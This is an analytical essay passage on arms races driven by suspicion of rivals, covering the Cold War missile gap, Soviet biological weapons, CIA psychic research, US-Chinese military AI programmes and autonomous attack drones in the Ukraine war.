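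The high estimate was partly a pretext, but it also reflected sincere fear. Even the CIA economists who had disproved the bomber forecast believed that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that the Air Force funded, received their intelligence through the Air Force. They tested their conclusions about American vulnerability by assuming attacks with 150 or 250 missiles, which seemed cautious beside a forecast of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. RAND's researchers, who influenced the public debate, thus came to sincerely believe figures that served the Air Force's interests.

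American secrecy made matters worse. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and as a result he was sceptical of the missile gap. But he would not tell Congress about the U-2 photographs or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, so his critics thought him complacent. He did not tell Congress that the bomber gap was "always a fiction" until January 1961, as he was leaving office, in a speech that Weapons and Warfare quotes.

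The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal paper, concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but says the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight caused it. The agency was defending its own record, but it was partly right. Sputnik alone would probably have led the United States to build more missiles, though the false estimates made it harder for officials to argue for fewer.

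### Soviet biological weapons after the ban

The Soviet Union, the suspicious state in this case, was also hiding a large programme of its own. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years in front of reporters. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from an earlier British draft. He also writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

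The expanded programme had five military facilities. Nearly 50 other institutes and plants worked for it under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. It employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people.

The Soviet belief that the United States had a biological weapons programme was true at first. In August 1967 a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of a successful American programme in chemical and biological warfare and called for matching preparations. After 1969 the belief was false, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how officials kept promoting it. He and Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended compulsory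 briefings. There the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

Evidence that the American programme had ended did little to change the official Soviet position. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that his visit had been superficial. Soviet officials could also argue that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of a closed laboratory could not disprove.

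They read American publications with the same suspicion. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published an article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only people of certain ancestries. Zilinskas points out that in the Soviet Union, publication in such a journal would almost always have meant official approval. A Soviet officer could easily have assumed the same was true in America.

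It is unclear how much of this the most senior officials believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence must have had reports showing that the American programme had closed, but may not have shared them with people lower down. Military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped generals and arms manufacturers get money for the weapons they wanted.

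American intelligence made the false belief easier to hold by starting a covert campaign in the late 1960s to imply that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). Some of the false information came through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, who passed on reports that the work had continued despite Nixon's decision. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever". Soviet leaders intensified their biological work in January 1973, at about the time the false reports were arriving.

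In a separate operation, the FBI presented Joseph Cassidy, a US Army sergeant, to a Soviet naval attaché in 1959 as a possible spy. Cassidy worked as a double agent for two decades. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reports Garthoff's remark that the operation may have spurred the Soviets to produce deadlier chemical and biological agents.

The clearest possible effect was on anthrax. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. They wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax work. Their claim covers only one part of the programme. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928, and its leaders approved the wider expansion more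 than a year before the intensification of January 1973.

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the expansion, and American deception is not among them:

- The existing programme gave its supporters an institution from which to argue for a better one.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading scientists told the Politburo that the country had to match American work on genetic engineering.
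- The armed forces had plenty of money and a habit of copying new Western technology.
- Military planners saw a use for such weapons in a war with the United States or China.
- The leadership expected to be able to keep the programme secret.

Fear of American weapons in this list is mainly an argument that scientists used, and some of them had other motives. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas doesn't know whether the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to get influence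 and funding.

His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons programme. It had produced so little in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. The prospect of American genetic weapons gave Smirnov a reason to keep it open and expand it. Leitenberg credits a "small coterie of scientists" with a central part in continuing the programme after the ban, in the version of his statement published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

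China may have mattered as much as the United States. The Soviet Union and China had fought along their border in 1969, and many of the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas questioned thought that China would be the target, but these scientists were not cleared to see the war plans. The archives remain closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. On the evidence so far, American deception probably strengthened the case for a programme that already had powerful supporters.

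The treaty provided no inspectors who might have found the Soviet programme, and American intelligence on it was poor throughout the 1970s. Its full size became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Soviet leaders knew about the concealment. The evidence includes a memo on biological weapons, published by the National Security Archive, that the Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent to Mikhail Gorbachev on 15 May 1990. In 1992, about twenty years after the expansion began, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the treaty. The United States never restarted its own offensive programme.

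### American research on psychic spying

American intelligence also paid for research into a capability that nobody had. In 1972 the CIA began funding work at the Stanford Research Institute in California on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant or hidden place using only the mind. The physicist Harold Puthoff, who founded the programme, recalled that the CIA officers who approached him were worried about how much the Soviet security services were spending on psychic research. Puthoff was not a neutral witness, but reports of Soviet work were one reason for the programme. The research later moved to a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, and lasted more than two decades at a total cost of about $20 million.

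Even if the Americans were right about the Soviet research, they could have been wrong about the danger it posed. A rival's spending on an idea is weak evidence that the idea works. It shows that someone there thinks the idea is worth trying, or has persuaded an official to pay for it. Soviet officials who heard about the American experiments could have made the same mistake.

A brief investigation was nevertheless a reasonable hedge because it was so cheap. If building the weapon in the earlier example had subtracted 0.05 points instead of 2, a suspicion of 0.6% would have justified it. The low cost also created little pressure to stop, and the programme continued for years without producing usable intelligence.

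In 1995 Congress asked the CIA to evaluate the work. The CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, which asked two outside experts with opposing views to review the laboratory experiments. The statistician Jessica Utts thought the experiments had already demonstrated a psychic effect. She saw little benefit in more attempts to prove it, since people who rejected the existing data would not accept anything else. The psychologist Ray Hyman agreed that the results were unlikely to be due to chance, but said that flaws in the experiments could have produced them and that independent laboratories had yet to repeat them.

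Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995), in *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*, also looked at how the intelligence services had used the viewers' reports. They found no case in which a report had guided an operation, because the reports were too vague and needed too much interpretation. The programme's sponsors could have asked for such a review much earlier, since it required no access to Soviet secrets. The government closed the programme that year, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

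## American and Chinese programmes that copy each other: battle networks and uncrewed combat aircraft

Since 2014 the United States and China have started military AI programmes that look more and more alike, especially networks that link sensors to weapons, and uncrewed aircraft that fly beside crewed fighters. Each country can learn far more about the other's military AI from speeches, budgets, air shows and public requests for bids than Cold War analysts could learn about Soviet forces from tail numbers and missile tests. Analysts can tell from these sources what the rival wants, but rarely how well its systems work.

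### The Third Offset and its Chinese readers

In November 2014 US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced an initiative to "sustain and advance America's military dominance for the 21st century" (quoted in War on the Rocks). Officials and commentators soon called it the Third Offset Strategy. An offset uses better technology to make up for an enemy's advantage, usually in numbers. *America's Third Offset Strategy* describes two earlier ones, both meant to counter the Soviet bloc's larger forces in Europe. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons, and a later Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, on superior American technology. The third was to draw on AI, hypersonic weapons, lasers and advanced computing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset*.

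Each country could argue that the other had started the contest. *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016) links China's modernisation goals to the threat from the precision weapons that the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War. China then built anti-ship missiles and air defences that could keep American forces at a distance. According to The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own ‘Offset’ Strategy?* (2019), Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary and the main architect of the Third Offset, later described it as a way to disrupt China's own offset strategy. Neither country had to suspect a secret weapon to respond in this way, because the United States had used its precision weapons openly and satellites can spot missiles of the kind China built.

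Chinese researchers wrote hundreds of papers on the American strategy within about two years. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, sorted their views into three groups. Some thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into a military competition that favoured the United States. Others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses, and the rest took it as a real attempt to stay ahead. Fan, a retired senior colonel of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote that the previous offset had contributed to the collapse of the Soviet economy, and that China and Russia would not "follow the track of the overturned cart".

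A government that suspects a trap has a reason to build less. In the earlier examples, a state armed because its rival's weapon might be real. The Chinese analysts who feared a trap suspected that the Americans wanted China to respond, so restraint looked safer. Fan himself took the strategy seriously, as a product of American anxiety about economic decline and confident rivals, but he expected China to go its own way and not match the United States programme for programme. He put China's defence budget at no more than 1.5% of its economy, against 3.5% for the United States.

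Fan also doubted that the Americans could afford the plan, since automatic budget cuts might take nearly $1 trillion from their defence spending over ten years. War on the Rocks raised a similar doubt about the American economy. Fan added that the strategy might help the US military get a larger research budget, the sort of motive that had sustained claims of a missile gap.

Fan thought China would probably invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, all of which also appear in his account of American plans. China had long built tools to exploit American weaknesses, but by December 2017 it was pursuing many of the technologies that the US military had made priorities, above all AI, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2017).

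The Jamestown Foundation states that China and Russia began focused research programmes in response to the American Third Offset strategy. Wood, writing more cautiously for the same organisation, agreed that Chinese planners were reacting to it, but noted that they were still acquiring stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, which the Americans already had. He also expected that some of the strategy was secret, as stealth had once been. If so, Chinese planners had to prepare for weapons that had not been made public.

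### Project Maven and "intelligentised" warfare

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to process drone footage and other images with AI. In *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times investigation published on 12 April 2026, Jack Shanahan, the lieutenant general who helped create Maven, explains its origins. He says American forces were collecting more video, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of, and no military laboratory could produce a solution in less than a couple of years. His explanation does not involve a Chinese rival to Maven. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over in 2019.

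China calls the addition of AI and other new technologies to its forces "intelligentisation". In testimony to a congressional commission, Stokes (2024) described it as the third stage of Chinese military modernisation, after mechanisation, which supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation, which links them through networks. China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and to be a world-class force by the middle of the century. Takagi (2025) writes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that intelligentisation has been the focus of Chinese military reform in recent years.

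Some Chinese writers first applied the idea to American weapons. Wood quotes three researchers at a Chinese state aerospace company who wrote in 2016 that Russia's jamming of satellite navigation in Ukraine had pushed the United States to make its systems more "intelligent". Their word, *zhinenghua*, is the one translators now render as "intelligentised". Their comments show that Chinese engineers were following American work closely before Maven began, but do not prove that the PLA took the concept from the Americans, because *zhinenghua* is an ordinary Chinese word.

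Americans were watching China too. At the 2016 air show in the southern city of Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together, and an animated film depicted the drones destroying a missile launcher.

Eight years later, many Chinese defence scholars still worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published in June 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The same scholars saw AI as a chance to catch up with the US military or overtake it. American officials worried about Chinese drones. Both worries could be justified, since the US may have better software while China can build more aircraft.

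### Replicator and the money for autonomous systems

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. Its purpose was to match Chinese military capabilities, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon bets on advanced autonomous solutions to match Chinese military capabilities*. The Cipher Brief reported that one fear behind the plan was that China could use uncrewed aircraft and vessels to overwhelm Taiwan's forces, and perhaps American ones, in a war over the island. The first purchases included the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

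The plan moved slowly for a response to an urgent threat. By 2025 members of Congress were criticising its progress, and it had no steady funding or permanent office, according to Defense One (2026). Late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

Spending on these systems is harder to track than the announcements about them. The Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in fiscal year 2026, about 1.4% of its total request, according to its *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion and surface vessels for $1.7 billion, with much smaller sums for underwater and ground systems. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* noted that the Pentagon had never made this a separate category, so there was no official total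 for earlier years. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) found that the money was spread over 348 budget lines.

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supply under attack) for the following year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That was four times the previous figure of $13.4 billion. The DAWG's own line rose far more, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought all the department's unmanned efforts together for the first time, including training and maintenance. Much of the DAWG's increase is therefore money that other offices would have spent. A foreign analyst who saw only the DAWG's line would conclude that American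 spending on autonomous weapons was about to grow more than 240-fold. The rise from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion is a better guide, though the two categories may not match exactly.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best public evidence of Chinese imitation comes from the PLA's own requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The CSET researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection of procurement documents, and the model also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese. This first report covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

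Many requests were for software that could combine data from different sensors to find ships, submarines or satellites. One described a "collaborative tactical cloud" to support reconnaissance and fire in several domains, such as land, sea and air. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The New York Times reported that Probasco had found China trying to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American programme that links sensors and weapons around the world so that a drone in one region can cue a strike from another. The CSET study does not name the network. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay by the study's researchers in *Foreign Affairs*, calls some of the requests "strikingly similar" to a wider American effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It also compares Chinese requests for large numbers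 of small, cheap drones to Replicator.

| American programme | Apparent Chinese counterpart | What outsiders cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control | Requests for systems that link sensors and weapons in several domains | Whether the PLA has a working network |
| Project Maven | Requests for software that recognises and tracks targets | How accurate it is and which units use it |
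| Replicator | Requests for many small, cheap drones | How many the PLA could use effectively in a war |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Drones designed to fly with crewed fighters | How much they can do without human commands |

The resemblance is the researchers' judgement, which others cannot easily check. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not identify individual documents because they are sensitive. Two armed forces with many sensors could also develop similar networks independently, because both need to get information to their weapons quickly. American programmes do seem to have influenced the PLA, but often the PLA wanted to defeat them rather than copy them. Probasco and colleagues found repeated requests for ways to detect American submarines and counter American satellites, much as Fan had predicted in 2017.

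Some requests had more to do with China's own weaknesses. The PLA wants software that helps commanders make decisions partly because its leaders do not trust the judgement of its officers, few of whom have combat experience. It would have this reason to buy such software even if the United States had none. In 2017, the year Maven began, China's national AI plan had already called for AI to support military command.

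Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly the PLA described sensitive projects. The PLA was trying to reach commercial companies that had not worked with the military before, which it could not do in secret. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA has also sought well-known civilian products such as DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. But these requests do not show that the PLA has working weapons. Most of the requests had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months for the work, and none was for a major weapons system. The study could not establish whether the companies delivered anything useful. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders could not accurately measure how far the PLA had integrated AI into its forces.

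### The aircraft at the Beijing parade

In September 2025 Xi and his guests, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, watched a military parade in Beijing that included several models of drone designed to fly beside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had concluded its own programme for such aircraft was behind China's. Officials then urged American companies to speed up. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making similar drones at a factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official said the early start was part of an effort to catch up with China.

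The American programme predates the parade. In spring 2024 The Cipher Brief reported that the US Air Force already wanted more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, and that China had shown a jet-powered drone meant to accompany crewed planes. The American counterpart, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, was also under way. The parade therefore explains at most why production began three months early, and the only public evidence for that link is one unnamed official's account.

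A parade shows an aircraft's size and shape, and that the government wants foreigners to see it. Spectators who see it on a lorry cannot tell how many more exist, how far it flies or whether its software can handle combat. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul pointed out in their essay that Chinese state media may oversell such systems. The 1955 Moscow air show led American analysts to overestimate the number of Soviet aircraft.

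A display of weapons is weak evidence that they work if the government would probably display them even if they didn't. In a made-up example, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the drones can fight without a pilot's commands, and that China would parade them 90% of the time if they could and 70% of the time if they could not. The parade should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 56%. If the 70% were 10% instead, the estimate should rise to 90%. American officials may also have had secret intelligence suggesting that the drones could do this, in which case the parade was a smaller part of their evidence.

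The New York Times found it unclear which country was furthest ahead, because much of the work is still in development and the budgets are classified. Intelligence officers from both countries therefore study each other's factories and arms sales as well as their displays. Factories are a better guide to how many weapons each country can make, and China can make autonomous weapons on a scale that the Pentagon cannot match. But analysts can learn little about the software from factories. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, said that "we don't really know how good the Chinese are" at military AI.

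The United States also puts on displays. In spring 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in an F-16 while AI flew it in a mock dogfight against a human pilot. He called it "roughly an even fight" and thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Chinese analysts who read about the flight could not know how the software would perform against an enemy that was jamming it or shooting back.

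### What Maven showed in the Iran war

About a week after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February 2026, a senior Pentagon official demonstrated Maven at a conference that Palantir streamed online. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the human part as "left click, right click, left click". An officer clicked on a row of white trucks outside a warehouse, and within seconds the software had suggested a weapon, calculated the fuel and ammunition needed, and produced a strike plan.

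This was better evidence than a parade, because the United States was using the system in a war. Maven ran with a military version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and helped generate thousands of targets in the first weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, attributed the pace partly to advanced AI tools. But the pace does not show that the targets were correct, and the demonstration took place at the software vendor's own event.

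Probasco thought the claims might be overstated. She thought much of the American advantage came from the amount of data available and the skill of the people using it. If she is right, the PLA, which has little combat data or experience, would not get the same results by copying the software. She also suspected that China "already has something like it". The requests that CSET studied date from 2023 and 2024, so the war cannot have prompted them, although it may lead to new ones.

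### Other reasons to build

China's long-term plans explain part of its programme better than any recent American announcement does. The PLA had set goals for 2020 and 2049 before it could have responded to Maven or Replicator, and AI continues a sequence that began with tanks and data networks. Those plans were partly a reaction to weapons that the United States had already used in war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made a related point to The New York Times when he compared AI to electricity, a technology that every armed force would adopt and that nobody describes as the subject of an arms race.

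Military contractors also gain when officials believe that a rival is ahead, as Convair did during the missile gap. Pentagon contracts for firms that specialise in AI have grown rapidly since 2017, and the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that Palantir and Anduril led the growth. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, argues that weapons like his may prevent wars between great powers. Growing sales do not show that these companies created the belief that a rival is ahead, and some technology firms have resisted military uses of their products. Google left Maven, and in March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk, partly because the company wanted to limit the use of its technology in automated weapons. In China the pressure comes mainly from the state, which offers subsidies and tax breaks to firms that adapt civilian products for military use.

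The wish for large numbers of weapons cheap enough to lose may be the strongest of the other explanations for American drone spending. When Pentagon officials presented the $53.6 billion request, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight with drones "at cost and scale". Replicator was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers, so it was partly a reaction to China. But that advantage comes from factories whose products anyone can buy, so the Pentagon could worry about it without suspecting a secret programme.

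In The New York Times' investigation, Shanahan is the one who connects the contest to secrecy. He warned of an "escalatory spiral" in which both countries field unsafe and untested systems because "we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us". He retired from the military in 2020, so this is an informed opinion, not a report of current intelligence. His warning fits the hurry after the parade better than it fits Maven, which he says he helped start for a different reason. Shortened tests of the Ohio drones would be direct evidence of the danger he described, but the investigation reports only that production began early.

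## How the war in Ukraine spread autonomous weapons

Russia and Ukraine have automated more and more of the piloting of their small attack drones. Neither side can keep these advances secret for long, because soldiers recover crashed drones and engineers take them apart. By contrast, American and Chinese analysts rarely see the inside of a rival's weapon and rely largely on parades and published requests for bids.

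### What a small drone can do without its pilot

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. Both armies protect valuable equipment with jammers, which drown out the pilot's commands with radio noise and often make the drone crash. Some units avoid jamming by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables. Others let software finish the flight. A New York Times reporter who repeatedly visited Ukrainian manufacturers and front-line units over 18 months described how this works in an article reposted as *Ukranian Drones*.

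Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, but a drone can find its way by comparing its camera images with a stored map. The American company Vermeer makes a one-pound box that does this with two cameras and a small computer. The box sends and receives no signals, so a jammer cannot affect it. By the summer of 2025, Ukrainian units were fitting it to long-range drones that attack targets inside Russia.

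Russia's V2U drone seems to navigate in a similar way. It probably compares its camera's view with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It has only one satellite-navigation module. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR (or GUR), took this as a sign that Russia had stopped relying on satellites because of Ukrainian jamming, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*.

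When the drone is near a target such as a lorry, the pilot can place a cursor over it in the video and press a button. The software then keeps the target in the centre of the picture and steers the drone towards it, even without a radio link. Ukrainian engineers call this pixel lock. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a module, Underdog, that adds it to other makers' drones. Early versions could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. In one test, a drone kept diving at a moving car whatever its driver did, though the car was alone on open farmland in daylight.

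Jammers had twice stopped ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A Ukrainian pilot then tried a Bumblebee, a quadcopter supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He locked it on to the building, and although he lost the link during the dive, the drone still hit the wall.

In all these cases a person picked the target. The final step is for software to pick it by searching the camera image for shapes it has learned to recognise. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, trained its software to find an oil-storage tank after the drone has flown hundreds of kilometres. A planner has already chosen the port or depot, so the software decides only which object there to hit. The company's founder says its quadcopters can also attack soldiers without supervision, but it is unclear whether anyone has used them that way.

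| Step | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | In use on long-range drones | Reported on the V2U and Molniya |
| Locking on and steering the last stretch | In daily use on several models | In use on several models |
| Choosing the target | In use against objects such as oil tanks; tested in Crimea on a drone with no radio link | Reported on the V2U and Molniya by Ukrainian examiners |

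Autonomous navigation reduces the number of drones needed to hit a target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that it raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that units with this technology often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two estimates are consistent, since a unit with a 12% success rate uses about eight drones per hit on average, and one with a 75% rate uses fewer than one and a half.

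### The Lancet and its successors

Russia had already exhibited the Lancet, a circling attack drone like the American Switchblade, in 2019. Outsiders found its later software harder to assess. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates the first Lancets with machine vision to the middle or end of 2023. In July of that year, the head of ZALA, the manufacturer, said on television that the drone used particular algorithms and not AI, according to Israel Noticias. Yet downed Lancets contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer designed to run AI. The denial may have rested partly on how he defined AI, because people disagree about whether software that follows a shape in a video qualifies.

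The computer showed what kind of software a Lancet could run, but not how well that software worked. Kallenborn told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that it was unclear whether the Lancet's autonomy was widespread or worked particularly well. After a Russian attack on central Kyiv in March 2026, the HUR reported that an operator still steered the Lancet in real time, while Russian engineers were trying to add autonomous guidance on Nvidia hardware (UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack*). An analyst who assumed in 2023 that a Lancet with an Nvidia computer could guide itself would have been at least two years early.

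The V2U appears to be more autonomous. The HUR traced it to a public event for tank crews in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. Russia was using it in combat by February 2025, and in June the HUR published a description of its parts. The HUR said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a newer Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, on a Chinese circuit board.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected captured V2U drones, described an attack by seven of the drones on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. They formed a circle, apparently recognising each other by the colours painted on their wings, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. If they chose these targets without a pilot, the software may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or Russian programmers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because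 both armies use them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that an armoured vehicle or howitzer is much easier for software to recognise.

The evidence conflicts on whether a pilot could have been steering. Long War Journal describes a V2U with a router and a Ukrainian SIM card, which would let a pilot fly it over the mobile phone network. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that lacked the parts an operator would need, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Russia changed the design over time. Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025) reports that there was also a reconnaissance version by August 2025, and that Beskrestnov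 said a courier model was still to come.

Better evidence comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station on 6 July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian examiners found that the Molniyas striking the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group was sending radio signals. The Jetson Orin computer was unencrypted, so the examiners could see its stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed the kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. An operator had probably programmed the flight to the petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there, such as propane tanks.

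The missing antennas strongly suggest autonomy by the test Kallenborn proposed for wreckage. But the evidence came from Ukrainian experts and officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian misconduct. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although the reporters photographed the computers in two others.

### How quickly one side copies the other

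Ukraine announced its own version of the Lancet in February 2024 and demonstrated drones the following month. This was within about nine months of the first Lancets with machine vision, although a demonstration can come long before large-scale use. Savage reported in *Ukraine conflict* that Ukraine wanted the new drones partly to overcome Russian jamming and strike more precisely.

In December 2024, Ukrainian pilots were flying the Bumblebee drone in early combat trials near Kupiansk, and Russian soldiers noticed strange new drones flying through their jamming. About four months later, in April 2025, a Russian drone company published a technical report on one recovered near the front. The company nicknamed the drone "Martian", assuming that its design descended from NASA's Mars helicopter, and stated that it could fly in "total radio silence".

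A second Russian analyst, Aleksandr Lyubimov, published a 49-page report on the Bumblebee the next month. He had found a photograph online of a broken Bumblebee salvaged from rubbish at a Michigan National Guard site, which suggested an American connection. He correctly judged that Ukraine was still testing the drone, and warned that Russia had no effective countermeasure. Neither report is evidence that Russia later copied it. The V2U is very unlikely to be a copy, because Russia had displayed it in Kazan about three months before those trials near Kupiansk.

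Engineers can learn only a limited amount about a drone's abilities by taking it apart. The Bumblebee's developers collected data from combat flights and sent new software to the drones over the internet. A Russian engineer who examined one wrecked in April would therefore learn about the April version, but the same airframe might be able to do more by June.

### How the technology spread beyond the war

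Much of the hardware is on general sale. Nvidia's Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and some Ukrainian drones run on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Ukrainian developers also use open-source vision software. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. Export controls make such parts harder to buy in bulk, but Russia has evidently found enough for several types of drone.

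Russia and its partners share drone parts, workers and combat experience. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran learns from Russia's combat use of Iranian Shahed attack drones, and has passed improved systems to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. The United States captured a Shahed, reverse-engineered it, and had sent the resulting drone, LUCAS, to its forces in the Middle East by December 2025.

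Western companies and armed forces also use what they learn in Ukraine. The US Air Force hired Vermeer to develop a version of its navigation system that looks at the sky instead of the ground. NATO is deploying Merops interceptor drones from Schmidt's operation along its eastern flank, after Ukrainian forces tested them against Shaheds. Litnarovych (2026) reported in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that Ukraine has offered its AI targeting technology to Britain. The software was trained under combat conditions that foreign armies could not easily reproduce on a test range.

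Some of the spread of autonomous weapons has little to do with this war. The Cipher Brief reported in 2024 that a Chinese manufacturer had marketed an uncrewed helicopter, the Blowfish, in the Middle East and South Asia. The helicopter could supposedly carry out precision strikes autonomously. Seven countries, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan, had bought other Chinese drones with some AI.

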